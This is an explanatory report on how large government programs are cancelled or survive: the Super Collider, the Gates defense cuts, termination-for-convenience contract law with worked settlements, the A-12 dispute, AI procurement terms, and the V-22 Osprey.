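The Senate never voted to end the collider. After the Senate's vote in September 1993, a conference committee met to settle the energy appropriation. The leaders of the appropriations committees kept House critics of the collider off the committee, and the conferees funded the project in full. *Looking Back* (1993), an account by the American Institute of Physics, suggests that this may have ruined any remaining chance of a compromise. Many House members resented being overruled by a few appropriators, and on October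 19 the House rejected the deal by almost two to one.

Two days later the conferees met again, this time with the leading opponents, Kansas Democrat Jim Slattery and New York Republican Sherwood Boehlert, present. After two hours they agreed to spend the year's $640 million on closing the project. The decision surprised many in Washington, according to AIP's *It's Over* (1993). The Senate could have held out, but the rest of the government's energy and water spending was in the same bill.

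President Bill Clinton officially supported the collider, so the case fits the definition of legislative cancellation, but only loosely. Some observers described the White House's effort as "medium", and a Texas senator complained that Clinton had not really tried to help.

### Why the Super Collider lost

The House voted to keep the collider in 1991 and to end it in 1992, though the cost estimate was $8.25 billion both times. The further rise to $11 billion can only have influenced the votes of 1993. Thomas Kirk, who had been the laboratory's deputy director during the closeout, did not think the price killed the collider. At a panel that Raddick reported for the American Physical Society, he said other large physics projects had doubled in cost and still found the money to finish.

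Kirk blamed management instead. The head of the magnet design team had no experience with magnets or extreme cold, and the project's three leaders in Texas rarely spoke to one another. The laboratory also lacked a working system for tracking its spending. These failures were real, but the most damaging publicity came in 1993, after the House had already voted once to stop the project. At a hearing that year, Representative John Dingell ranked the collider "among the worst projects we have seen" for contract mismanagement. The scandal may have helped widen the margin against the collider from 51 votes in June 1992 to 130 a year later.

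The lack of foreign money fits the timing better. The budget counted on $2.6 billion from Texas and other governments. Texas promised $900 million, which left $1.7 billion to come from abroad, but only India made a pledge, of $50 million. European governments were committed to their own laboratory, CERN. The Reagan administration had also announced the collider as an American project under American leadership, which gave other governments less reason to contribute. Japan was the last real hope, but President George H. W. Bush secured no money when he visited Tokyo in early 1992. The House voted against the collider that June. Foreign money mattered much less to senators, which may be one reason they kept supporting the project.

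Riordan (2000), in *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider*, emphasizes the end of the Cold War, which changed priorities in science and made reducing the deficit seem more urgent. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, between the House's vote to keep the collider and its first vote to end it, in 1992. But a recession and growing opposition to deficits came at about the same time, so the dates alone can't show how much the end of the Cold War mattered. A constitutional amendment requiring a balanced budget had narrowly failed in the House six days before the 1992 vote, and some of its supporters were probably looking for something to cut.

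The 1992 election brought many new members into the House, many of whom had promised to cut spending. AIP reports that 81 of the 113 who took part in the key House vote of 1993 opposed the collider. But without the new members' votes, the collider would still have lost by about 200 to fewer than 120, and the House had turned against it before they were elected.

The choice of site had narrowed the project's support years earlier. In 1987, 25 states submitted proposals, and each had a reason to back the collider until the Energy Department chose Texas in 1988. Contracts in other states made up for only part of the lost support. A spokesman for the laboratory said that the collider was big enough to be visible but did not support enough jobs across the country to protect it, unlike the space station, which survived in 1993. Yet the House still voted to continue the collider in 1991, three years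 after the site was chosen.

Physicists had also been divided over the collider from early on. Those who studied solids and liquids feared that it would take money from the rest of the field. David Goldston, then an aide to Boehlert, said their objections influenced Congress. Few members understood the project. One member of the House subcommittee that funded it told an Energy Department witness, "no one can challenge you, because we don’t know a damn thing." The objections may have mattered because members who could not judge the physics could still see that physicists disagreed about whether the collider was worth the price.

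### Which conditions made the difference

Most of the proposed causes appear in both cases, but many were also present when Congress was still voting to continue.

| Condition | Clinch River | Super Collider | Present while Congress still supported it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep rise in cost | $400 million to at least $3.6 billion | $4.4 billion to about $11 billion | Yes, in both |
| Too little outside money | Industry's share fell from 64% to 9% | One foreign pledge, of $50 million | Yes, in both, though hopes for Japan lasted until 1992 |
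| Weaker purpose | Cheap uranium, fewer reactors | End of Cold War rivalry | Partly, in both |
| Poor management | Badly chosen site, neglected licensing | Weak leadership and accounting | Yes, but the worst publicity about the collider came later |
| Divided experts | Nuclear scientists disagreed | Physicists disagreed | Yes, in both |
| Pressure to cut spending | Strong by 1982 | Strong by 1992 | Less so at Clinch River in 1977 |
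| Conservatives and liberals opposed together | From 1981–82 | Yes | Few conservatives opposed Clinch River in 1977; the collider's opponents were too few in 1991 |
| Weakened protector | Baker planned to retire | Bush lost the 1992 election | No, but the House turned first |

Cost growth and missing outside money therefore can't be enough on their own to cause a cancellation. Clinch River's cost estimate had already risen more than fivefold when both chambers voted to save it in 1977. These problems gave opponents good arguments, but for years they could not win enough votes.

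Congress turned against both projects when members who had no objection to the technology began to treat each project as a test of whether they were serious about controlling spending. Opponents no longer had to persuade colleagues that breeder reactors were dangerous or that the Higgs boson was unimportant. The spending argument let conservatives join environmentalists in opposing Clinch River, and Boehlert called the collider "good science" that the country could not afford.

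A powerful supporter could delay cancellation. In both cases the House turned against the project first and the Senate rescued it, Clinch River in December 1982 and the collider in August 1992. Clinch River then lasted ten more months and the collider fourteen. During those months, Baker announced his retirement and Bush, a Texan, lost the presidency to a less enthusiastic successor. It is hard to say how much either event mattered, because Baker was still majority leader when Clinch River lost, and the collider still had a majority in the Senate.

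Congress also had an advantage over Carter, who could not veto the reactor without vetoing the rest of the bill. Members could vote on an amendment that removed the reactor but kept their colleagues' projects. They first had to be allowed to offer the amendment, which is why the backers of both projects put so much effort into controlling procedure.

### What stopping cost

Stopping either project cost much less than finishing it would have. GAO's *Termination Cost of the Clinch Breeder Reactor Plant Project* (1981) estimates that ending the reactor would have cost $152 million to $350 million in 1979 and $248 million to $422 million in 1981. In 1983 the government thought the plant needed another $2.5 billion. The collider's shutdown began with $640 million, while finishing it would have taken about $9 billion. Spending on Clinch River had passed $1 billion by the end of 1981, and spending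 on the collider passed $2 billion, including $400 million from Texas.

The Clinch River project never hired its main construction workforce, which limited the number of people who lost jobs. Crews had blasted 675,000 cubic yards of rock to make room for the reactor. The project's partners found no other industrial use for the site and proposed to restore the land, according to a ruling by the federal nuclear regulator (NRC, 1985). The regulator's staff inspected the restoration that December.

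The collider was about a fifth complete when Congress canceled it. It employed some 2,000 people in and around Dallas, including about 200 scientists. Full-time staff got up to 90 days of termination pay, and many lost money on their homes because so many people were selling at once. A survey the following year found that about half of the scientists had left physics, some of them for finance. Contractors had dug almost 15 miles of tunnel and 17 access shafts. By 2013 the shafts were full of earth, rainwater was collecting in what remained of the tunnel, and a chemical company was using the buildings.

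## Cancellation by the executive: the Gates defense cuts of 2009

In an executive cancellation, a president or minister decides to end a program and then has to keep the legislature from reversing the decision. Carter failed to do this with Clinch River. Dick Cheney also failed as Secretary of Defense, when Congress kept funding the V-22 Osprey despite his attempt to end it. But Robert Gates, who held the same office under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, announced plans on April 6, 2009, to end, cap or postpone about a dozen major weapon programs, and by December Congress had accepted most of them.

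The executive has an advantage in canceling a program because, once the budget request leaves it out, the program's supporters need a majority in Congress to restore the money. If the president is willing to veto the whole bill over the program, they need two-thirds of both chambers.

### What Gates announced

In *Budget Press Briefing*, Gates (2009) argued that the military was spending too much on weapons for fighting another advanced military and too little on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Some of the programs were also in serious trouble. The cost of 23 new presidential helicopters had risen from $6.5 billion to over $13 billion, and they were six years late. The Army's planned vehicles had thin armor because their designers expected better information about the enemy to compensate, which seemed doubtful after years of close combat in Iraqi cities.

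The Congressional Research Service report *Defense* follows Gates's proposals through the two laws that set defense spending for fiscal 2010, an authorization signed in October and an appropriation signed in December.

| Program | Gates's decision | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| F-22 stealth fighter | Stop at 187 aircraft | Agreed, but required the Air Force to keep the production tools |
| Vehicles of Future Combat Systems, the Army's modernization program | Cancel; estimated cost over $87 billion | Agreed, but ordered the Army to start new vehicle programs |
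| VH-71 presidential helicopter | Cancel | Agreed, but added $100 million to save some of the technology |
| CSAR-X combat rescue helicopter | Cancel | Agreed |
| Transformational Satellite, for military communications | Cancel the $26 billion program; buy two more satellites of an existing type | Agreed |
| Missile defense | Cancel the Multiple Kill Vehicle and a second laser-armed aircraft; add no interceptors in Alaska | Agreed, but required the interceptor production line to stay open during a review |
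| C-17 transport aircraft | Stop at 205 aircraft | Paid $1.5 billion for ten more |

The cuts did not shrink the defense budget. Excluding the wars, Obama asked for about $534 billion, $10 billion more than the Bush administration had planned. About $8 billion of that difference came from moving costs between accounts, which still left a small increase. Opponents therefore had trouble arguing that Gates was weakening defense to save money.

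### Preparing the decision

Gates made the decisions during more than three months of private meetings and had everyone involved sign a nondisclosure agreement. Participants promised not to tell their subordinates, Congress, the press or even one another what they had discussed, according to the June edition of Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* (2009). A Pentagon spokesman quoted in *Gates calls for forthright, collegial budget discussions* (Garamone, 2009) said that leaks could discourage people from speaking freely. Secrecy also gave contractors and their allies in Congress less time to organize. The secrecy was incomplete, since *Budget Gag Orders Stopped Leaks* (2009) had already reported the plan to cancel the Army vehicles.

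Defense secretaries normally wait for the president to send the budget to Congress. Gates announced the decisions a month early and all together, saying people could not understand the changes "in isolation from one another". A single package made it harder to defend one program without saying which other program should lose money to fund it. When the Senate Armed Services Committee later added F-22s, for example, it took part of the money from military personnel and operations.

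The package also included a replacement for the F-22, the F-35, a newer stealth fighter that is better at attacking ground targets but less capable against other fighters. Gates proposed buying 30 F-35s in 2010, up from 14 the year before, and eventually 2,443. Lockheed Martin made both aircraft, and two weeks after the announcement its chief financial officer said the company would stop lobbying for the F-22.

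Gates also had the public support of the military's leaders. The chairman and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff endorsed the whole package. Air Force Secretary Michael Donley and the service's top general, Norton Schwartz, wrote in the Washington Post on April 13 that it was time to move on from the F-22. Both owed their positions partly to Gates, who had dismissed their predecessors in 2008, officially over lapses in handling nuclear weapons. Senator Saxby Chambliss of Georgia, where Lockheed assembled the F-22, complained that every official on the administration's side was a political appointee.

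It also helped that Gates was a Republican appointee serving a Democratic president, and that the Bush administration had already planned to buy only 183 F-22s. Republicans could not easily dismiss the cap as a Democratic idea, and Democrats had reason to support their new president.

In a Chicago speech that July, reprinted in the Congressional Record (2009), Gates explained why earlier secretaries had failed to end programs. He blamed legislators, contractors, and parts of the military that worked against cuts through retired officers, some of them paid consultants to the industry. Gates was less diplomatic in his memoir, *Duty*. An excerpt on the Barnes & Noble website describes a "political war with Congress every day I was in office". A hostile review in Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that Gates boasted of the cancelled Air Force programs as "notches on my budget gun" and accuses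 him of using facts selectively.

### The Senate vote on the F-22

Congress did not accept the F-22 decision at first. In June the House Armed Services Committee voted 31 to 30 to fund parts for 12 more aircraft, and the full House passed the bill with that funding. The Senate Armed Services Committee then voted 13 to 11 to spend $1.75 billion on seven more. Its chairman, the Democrat Carl Levin, and its senior Republican, John McCain, had opposed the purchase and proposed an amendment to remove the money.

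On July 13 Obama wrote to Levin promising to veto any bill that continued F-22 production. Neil Abercrombie, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the aircraft, had already dismissed the possibility of a veto because he thought Congress would easily override one on a defense bill while the country was fighting two wars. But to override a veto, the F-22's backers would have needed 67 votes in the Senate if every member voted, and they were not sure of even 51. The bill also authorized spending rather than providing the money, so a veto alone would not have cut off funds to the troops.

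Levin withdrew the amendment when support looked weak, according to the August edition of Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* (2009). Over the next week, Gates gave his Chicago speech, and Vice President Joe Biden, a senator for 36 years, lobbied undecided former colleagues. Levin and McCain then brought the amendment back, and the Senate approved it by 58 to 40 on July 21.

Republicans voted 25 to 15 to continue F-22 production. The 15 who voted to stop it included Tom Coburn and Jim DeMint, two of the Senate's strongest opponents of federal spending. Fourteen Democrats and Joseph Lieberman, an independent who caucused with them, voted to continue it.

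Jobs were central to the debate. Christopher Dodd of Connecticut, where Pratt & Whitney built the engines, said that ending production would endanger 25,000 jobs directly and 95,000 in all. He warned that skilled workers would leave before F-35 production grew enough to employ them. Levin replied that the Pentagon planned to buy 70 F-35s the next year and 109 the year after.

Holman reported in *Senate Vote Against F-22 Funds a Win for Obama* that companies in 44 states worked on the aircraft. The other six states have only 12 senators, so at least 46 of the 58 senators who voted to stop production represented states with some of the work. Large local contracts seem to have mattered much more, since all eight senators from Connecticut, Georgia, Texas and Washington, which had some of the biggest shares of the work, voted to continue production.

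Air bases may also have influenced votes. Alaska and New Mexico had F-22 squadrons, and Hawaii expected one. All six senators from these states voted to continue production. Daniel Inouye of Hawaii said that, to his knowledge, no job in the state depended on producing the aircraft. But both senators from Virginia, home to the first F-22 squadrons, voted to stop it. These votes are consistent with Lindsay's finding that ideology usually predicts votes on weapons better than local contracts do, as long as the contracts are small.

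The amendment changed only the Senate's authorization bill, so the appropriators could still have paid for more aircraft. Inouye and John Murtha, who led the two defense appropriations subcommittees, supported the F-22. After the vote, Murtha said the debate was over, and Inouye said appropriators generally followed the authorizers. The final laws contained no money for new F-22s.

### Was 187 enough?

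Gates said the military had advised him that it had no requirement for more than 187 F-22s, which is hard to reconcile with what Air Force leaders said. The service had long wanted 381 aircraft. Schwartz said in February 2009 that months of analysis supported a smaller fleet of 243, which would carry moderate risk. Even after endorsing the cap, he said in April that "243 is the military requirement" but that the Air Force could not afford it. Donley put the cost of the extra aircraft at more than $13 billion.

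The Air Force leaders' argument therefore seems mainly about priorities. They thought a major war was unlikely for several years and preferred to spend the money elsewhere. That is a reasonable defense of the cap, but it differs from Gates's statement that he would have made the same decision with a larger budget.

The administration's evidence was also weak. General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told senators in July that a recent study supported ending F-22 production. A Pentagon spokesman later described it as two "work products" and "not so much a study", and Cartwright had to correct his testimony. General John Corley, who commanded the Air Force's combat aircraft, wrote to Chambliss that he knew of no study showing that 187 F-22s were enough. Even Representative Joe Sestak, a critic of the aircraft, said that the announcement lacked a strategic explanation.

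Gates replied that demands for more analysis were often a way to preserve the status quo. This has some merit, since a program's backers can always ask for another study. But the secrecy had prevented outsiders from checking the reasoning before the decision. John Hamre, a former deputy secretary of defense who admired Gates, worried that the press was treating anyone who questioned the cuts as self-serving.

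Gates's forecasts were too optimistic. In Chicago he said that China would have no comparable stealth fighters by 2020, while the United States would have nearly 1,100. China's J-20 first flew in January 2011 and entered service in 2017. The promise of the F-35 as a replacement had helped to win the Senate vote, but deliveries fell well behind the American plan.

The two sides also gave different prices for the F-22. McCain cited $350 million per aircraft, roughly the program's $65 billion total cost divided by 187 aircraft. Chambliss cited $140 million, the price under the existing production contract. The Senate committee's plan to buy seven more came to $250 million each. The $350 million average was the wrong figure for this decision because it included money already spent on development.

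### How much Gates really cancelled

Gates capped the number of F-22s and described this as completing the program. The cap was far below the roughly 750 aircraft the Air Force had once planned to buy, but by then the government had paid for development and had a usable fleet. Inouye thought this was a poor time to stop. He pointed to the B-2 bomber, which ended at 21 aircraft costing more than $2 billion each, although the manufacturer had offered to build more for about $600 million apiece.

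The helicopters, the communications satellite and the Army vehicles fit the definition of cancellation much better, and Congress defended them less. None had reached full production, so fewer workers and places depended on them. Congress approved about half of the $427 million the administration requested for ending the vehicle contracts. Money left over from the previous year could cover some of the rest.

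The needs behind several of the cancelled programs remained, as Gates had expected. He had promised to look for another presidential helicopter and to restart the Army's vehicle program with competitive bidding. Sikorsky won contracts in 2014 for both a new presidential helicopter and a new rescue helicopter. The Army began another armored vehicle program and cancelled it, also in 2014. Leaving room for new programs probably made the cancellations easier for Congress to accept, but it also reduced the potential savings.

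### The second engine for the F-35

The Defense Department was paying to develop two engines for the F-35. Pratt & Whitney made the main one, and General Electric and Rolls-Royce were developing an alternative. Supporters of the alternative hoped that competition would lower prices and that a fault in one engine would not ground every aircraft. The Bush and Obama administrations both considered the alternative engine an unnecessary expense.

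The engine did worse than the F-22 on the Senate floor in July 2009. Senators voted 59 to 38 against an amendment supporting it and then removed its funding. But House and Senate negotiators restored it in the final bill, and Obama signed laws that authorized $560 million for the engine and appropriated $465 million.

The administration's threat was weaker this time. Obama had promised to veto any bill with more F-22s, but for the engine, officials said only that his advisers would recommend a veto if the bill would "seriously disrupt" the F-35 program, which left him free to sign. Gates objected strongly to more C-17s but did not mention a veto, and Congress bought ten. These cases suggest that legislators paid close attention to the wording, although the administration may have saved its firmest threat for the fight it cared about most.

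The House voted 231 to 193 to keep the engine in May 2010. That November's election brought in many new Republicans who had promised to cut spending. In February 2011 the House voted 233 to 198 to remove the money, even though General Electric had a large engine plant near the district of the new Speaker, John Boehner. The Defense Department terminated the contract in April 2011, two years after Gates had announced the first cuts.

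## Termination for convenience: the legal right to stop a contract

In 2009, the Defense Department canceled its contracts for the presidential helicopter and the Army vehicles through termination for convenience, the right to end a contract even if the contractor is not at fault. A private buyer who did this would usually have to pay the profit the contractor expected to earn on the unfinished work, but the government does not.

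*52.249-2 Termination for Convenience of the Government (Fixed-Price)* (2012), the Federal Acquisition Regulation's standard clause for fixed-price contracts, allows termination "in whole or, from time to time, in part" when the contracting officer decides that doing so is in the government's interest. A contracting officer is an official authorized to sign and change contracts for an agency. On a large program, someone much more senior usually makes the real decision, but the officer still has to issue the notice.

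Almost any reason for ending a contract can count as being in the government's interest. The Congressional Research Service's *Terminating Contracts for the Government's Convenience* lists reasons that courts and contract appeals boards have accepted, including that the agency no longer needed the goods, the work was proving too costly, relations with the contractor had broken down, or the agency wanted to avoid a dispute with Congress.

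### From notice to settlement

The contracting officer sends a written notice with the date and extent of the termination. The contractor must stop the work at once, place no new orders for it and end the related subcontracts. Subcontractors have no contract with the government, so they settle with the company that hired them, which includes the cost in its own claim.

Within 120 days of the termination, the contractor lists the materials, parts and half-finished work it has on hand. The government can take any of this, along with the drawings. The contractor tries to sell the rest, and the proceeds reduce what the government owes. The contractor has a year to submit a settlement proposal, which it then negotiates with a termination contracting officer. If they can't agree, the officer sets the amount and the contractor can appeal.

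*FAR Overhaul*, the government's rewritten termination rules, lets an agency reinstate work after sending a termination notice if it still needs the items and the contractor agrees in writing. But it also gives the termination officer 30 days to recommend releasing money that the settlement won't need, so the funds for a restart may soon be gone.

### A worked settlement

Suppose a company has a $1 billion fixed-price contract. It expects to spend $900 million and make a $100 million profit. The government terminates the contract when the work is half done and the company has delivered nothing.

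| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost of the work done | $450 million |
| Profit on that work | $50 million |
| Settlements with subcontractors for unfinished orders | $30 million |
| Accounting, legal and storage costs of closing down | $10 million |
| Total | $540 million |
| Less payments the company received during the work | $400 million |
| Still to pay | $140 million |

The company doesn't get the other $50 million of profit it would have earned by finishing, or compensation for business it lost elsewhere. It also earns no profit on the last two costs. The total, excluding the expense of closing down, can't exceed the contract price.

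A company that was heading for a loss gets less. Suppose the contract price is $1 billion, the whole job would have cost the company $1.25 billion, and it has spent $625 million. The government allows no profit and multiplies the company's costs by the ratio of the price to the full cost, which is 0.8. The company recovers $500 million of its $625 million, so it still takes a loss on the work it has done.

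Many development contracts are cost-reimbursement contracts, under which the government pays the contractor's allowable costs plus a fee. If the government terminates the contract, it pays the costs incurred so far and part of the fee, usually based on how much of the work is complete.

### Other ways to stop the work

In procurement law, "cancellation" refers only to ending the remaining years of a multiyear contract. It is one of several ways the government can end a contract, and the contractor's payment depends on which one the government uses.

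| Route | When the government can use it | What the contractor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Termination for convenience | At any time before the contract expires | Costs, profit on work done, closing-down expenses |
| Termination for default | When the contractor fails to perform or is clearly going to | Payment for accepted work; it may owe the extra cost of buying elsewhere |
| Change that removes work | When the change stays within the contract's general scope | An adjusted price |
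| Cancellation of a multiyear contract | Between fiscal years, for all the remaining years | A charge up to a ceiling that falls each year |
| Letting an option lapse | When the date for using the option passes | Usually nothing |

Letting an option lapse is the cheapest way to end a contract because the contractor never had a right to the extra work. Terminating for default can also be cheap, but if a court later finds that the contractor was not in default, it normally treats the termination as one for convenience, and the government has to pay on that basis.

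The Congressional Research Service notes that a law forbidding an agency to end a program would generally not stop the agency from terminating the program's contracts.

### How the right became nearly unlimited

The government had the right to terminate contracts for convenience before contracts included a clause for it. After the Civil War, the Navy suspended contracts for equipment it no longer needed, although the contracts did not provide for this. In *United States v. Corliss Steam Engine Company* (1876), the Supreme Court held that the Navy had the power to suspend the work and settle with the company. The Court reasoned that the public would suffer if departments could not adapt their contracts to events.

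During the First World War, Congress gave the president power to cancel war contracts, and the Supreme Court later treated that power as an implied term of those contracts. A 1944 law set out how to compensate companies as the government ended hundreds of thousands of orders at the close of the Second World War. Regulations then extended the termination for convenience clause to peacetime contracts. In 1963 the Court of Claims ruled that the clause applied to an Army housing contract that had omitted it.

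In *Torncello v. United States* (1982), the Court of Claims tried to restore a limit on termination for convenience. The Navy had signed a maintenance contract with one company, knowing that another would do some of the work for less, and then gave all of that work to the cheaper company. When the first company sued, the Navy argued that it had in effect terminated for convenience. The court found a breach of contract. Its leading opinion held that the government could use the clause only if circumstances had changed since it signed. Otherwise the government would have promised nothing in return for the company's commitment, since it could leave the contract at will.

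The changed-circumstances test from *Torncello* lasted 14 years. In *Krygoski Construction Company v. United States* (1996), the Army Corps of Engineers had hired a company to demolish buildings at an abandoned airfield in Michigan. The job involved much more asbestos than the Corps had estimated, so the Corps terminated the contract and invited new bids. The trial judge applied *Torncello* and found a breach. The appeals court reversed and declined to follow the test. A contracting officer's decision to terminate is conclusive unless the officer acts in bad faith or clearly abuses discretion.

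Few contractors can prove either. Courts presume that officials act in good faith, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Government's Broad Power to Terminate Procurement Contracts* (2025) explains that a contractor generally needs clear and convincing evidence that officials meant to harm it. Agencies also may not terminate a contract just to get the same work done more cheaply. In 2010 an appeals board ruled against the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, for doing this to a construction company. Neither limit does much to help backers of a program the government sincerely wants to end. Even a contractor that wins such a case normally gets money, including lost profit, but does not get the work back.

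### The A-12 and the price of alleging default

The A-12 was to be a stealthy attack aircraft for the Navy's carriers. In 1988 McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics agreed to develop it under a fixed-price contract worth about $4.8 billion. In April 1990 Dick Cheney, then Secretary of Defense, told Congress that the program was going well. Weeks later the companies told the Navy that they were far behind schedule and that the cost would exceed the contract price by more than they could absorb. Cheney refused to rescue the contract with more money, and on January 7, 1991, the Navy terminated it for default.

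The Navy had paid the companies about $2.7 billion. It demanded the return of about $1.35 billion for work it had never accepted. The companies sued that June, asking the court to treat the termination as one for convenience, which would entitle them to their costs.

The trial judge agreed with the companies in the mid-1990s, finding that the Navy had ended the contract because Cheney withdrew support, not because it had properly judged them to be in default. In 1998 he awarded them about $1.2 billion. The appeals court overturned this in 1999 and told him to decide whether the companies had defaulted. He ruled in 2001 that they had. The appeals court rejected his legal test in 2003. He reached the same result in 2007, and the appeals court upheld that ruling in 2009.

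The companies also argued in their defense that the government had withheld what it had learned about stealth from earlier secret aircraft. The courts would not examine this defense because it involved state secrets. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that if secrecy kept the companies from defending themselves, the government could not collect on its claim of default. The Court left the money where it had been when the lawsuit began and sent one remaining question back to the lower courts. The two sides settled in January 2014. Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas, gave the Navy three electronic-warfare aircraft, and General Dynamics gave it credit toward a destroyer. Together these were worth about $400 million.

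The government spent 23 years in court to recover less than a third of what it had demanded, though it also avoided paying the $1.2 billion. If the Navy had terminated for convenience, it would have owed the companies much of their costs but could probably have settled within a few years. Either kind of termination would have ended the aircraft program. Work stopped in January 1991, and the lawsuit was only about money. The Navy still needed attack aircraft, so it bought a larger version of the F/A-18 from McDonnell Douglas.

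### Does the clause make programs easy to end?

Termination for convenience makes government contracts legally easy to end. The contractor can't hold the government to the contract, and the government knows roughly what it will owe. But Congress can still save a program, as it did with the V-22, even though Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had the same legal power over the V-22 as over the A-12.

NASA's Constellation program, which was to return astronauts to the Moon, shows that a president can seek to cancel a program while the law restricts the agency's ability to end it. Late in 2009 Congress forbade NASA to spend that year's money on ending the program. President Obama proposed ending it anyway in February 2010. US law generally bars agencies from committing more money than they have, and that June NASA told its contractors to hold back about $1 billion of their remaining funds to cover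 possible termination costs. Work slowed, although NASA had terminated nothing. Members of Congress accused NASA of secretly ending the program, but GAO found that NASA had not broken the law. That autumn Congress ordered NASA to build a new heavy rocket and to use Constellation's existing contracts where it could.

Backers can also cite the settlement cost as a reason to continue. The administration had asked for $2.5 billion to close Constellation, and the program's defenders complained of paying so much for nothing. In the worked example, backers could object that the government would spend $540 million without getting a finished system. But $400 million of that is spent either way, so the choice is between paying another $140 million to stop and another $600 million to finish. According to the Congressional Research Service, GAO has found that termination costs are generally not large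 enough by themselves to justify continuing.

The cost of cancelling a contract depends on how it is written. In October 2010 the British prime minister, David Cameron, told Parliament that cancelling the second of two aircraft carriers would cost more than building it, because of commitments the previous government had made to the shipbuilders. Britain built both. The 1983 plan to guarantee private investment in the Clinch River reactor would have protected that project in a similar way. Backers who expect a later government to oppose their project therefore have reason to negotiate expensive exit terms while the current government supports it.

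The largest recent use of the right came in 2025, when the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency pressed agencies to end contracts in bulk. By October it listed more than 13,000 terminations. Much of the savings it claimed came from the unused part of contract ceilings, which are the most an agency can order under a contract. The government had never been obliged to spend that money. It also still owed money for finished work, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court refused to block an order requiring the government to pay aid groups and contractors nearly $2 billion.

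These terminations show how fast an administration can act when it faces little organized resistance. Most of the contracts were for things like consulting, training, foreign aid and subscriptions, so the terminations are weak evidence of how fast it could cancel a half-built aircraft with suppliers in 40 states.

### New rules for settlements

The same administration is rewriting the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal purchases. In 2025 it issued model texts, which nearly all agencies adopted before formal rules were ready. The model text on termination kept the old deadlines, but in June 2026 the council in charge of the regulation proposed cutting the time to submit a settlement proposal from a year to 90 days, and inventory lists from 120 days to 60. The proposed rule would also let officials decide case by case whether a large claim needs an audit, according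 to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

Lawyers at Covington & Burling object in Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Proposes 90 Day Deadline for Termination Settlement Proposals* (2026) that contractors would have to produce as much information in a quarter of the time. A company with several layers of subcontractors might have to guess at some costs and could then be accused of making a false claim. By late September the council had started eight of its 12 planned rulemakings and had given no date for final rules, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). Faster settlements would make terminated programs somewhat harder to revive, because contractors would dispose of parts and release subcontractors sooner.

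### Commercial products and AI

When the government buys a commercial product or service, it uses a simpler clause. It pays the contractor a percentage of the price that matches the percentage of the work done, plus reasonable charges that the contractor can show resulted from the termination. The contractor doesn't have to follow the government's cost accounting rules. The government can end the contract whenever it likes, but it needs the contractor's agreement to change the terms.

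The two clauses can lead to very different payments when a supplier spends most of its money early. Suppose a supplier has spent $300 million preparing for a $1 billion contract and has done 10% of the work. The standard clause would generally cover the $300 million and add some profit. Under the commercial clause, the supplier would get $100 million and, to recover the rest of its loss, would have to prove that the termination caused it. An AI company that buys computing capacity for a government customer could be in this position.

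Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the June draft of GSA's proposed terms for buying large language models. The company selling a model would keep ownership of it. The company would have to pay to remove the system only if the agency terminated "for cause", the commercial term for default, because the company had been notified in writing that the model broke the government's rules against bias and had failed to fix it. After termination, the agency would keep its data and the company could go on developing the model, whereas an agency that ends a shipbuilding contract can take the unfinished hull.

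Defense agencies also buy AI through "other transactions", agreements that Congress has exempted from most procurement rules. No standard termination clause applies, so the parties negotiate how either can end the agreement and who pays if that happens. In 2025 the Pentagon used these agreements to buy prototypes from several AI companies. Its agreement with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was worth up to $200 million.

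In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the company's limits on military use of Claude. An official conceded to Axios that the military would have trouble replacing the model quickly (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). President Trump then ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but ExecutiveGov reported that the Pentagon and some others had six months to phase it out. By mid-March the government had terminated the contract, and OpenAI and xAI had signed new ones (Curry, *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute*, 2026). The Pentagon continued to use AI after changing suppliers. *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (Business Law Today, 2026) reports that later that month a federal court declared the Pentagon's punitive measures against Anthropic unlawful and blocked them with a preliminary injunction.

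## Failed cancellation: programs that survived determined opponents

Cost overruns came before almost every cancellation described so far, but they may be just as common among programs that survived. Suppose a government runs 100 programs, 90 of them go over budget, and it cancels 20 by drawing lots. About 18 of the 20 cancelled programs will have gone over budget, but so will about 72 of the 80 survivors, which is the same 90%. Someone who studied only the cancelled programs would wrongly conclude that overruns lead to cancellation. The 90% rate is realistic, since Flyvbjerg and colleagues found overruns in almost nine out of ten transport projects.

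Finding out what makes cancellation possible requires comparing cancelled programs with ones that had the same problems and continued, such as the V-22 Osprey, the space station and the Space Launch System. These three are famous and hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how often programs survive, but even one survivor can show that a supposed cause of cancellation isn't enough by itself.

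### The V-22 Osprey

The V-22 takes off with its rotors pointing up, like a helicopter, then tilts them forward and flies like an airplane. The Marine Corps wanted it to carry 24 troops at about 290 miles an hour, replacing the CH-46 helicopters it had flown since the Vietnam War. Bell Helicopter in Texas and Boeing's helicopter division near Philadelphia agreed in 1986 to develop it under a fixed-price contract worth about $1.7 billion. The Army had planned to buy 231 but dropped out, apparently to protect funding for its own new helicopter, according to *To Clip an Osprey's Wings* (Jensen, 1991).

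The first V-22 prototype flew in March 1989. Five weeks later Dick Cheney, the new Secretary of Defense, who had orders to cut about $10 billion from the budget, asked Congress to end the program. He said helicopters could perform the V-22's mission, which he called "very narrow". David Chu, the Pentagon's head of program analysis, had opposed the aircraft for years but had failed to persuade three earlier secretaries.

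By December 1991, Cheney claimed to have cancelled or stopped production of more than 100 weapon systems, according to a Washington Post article that Jensen quotes. He failed to end the V-22, which had unusually well-placed backers.

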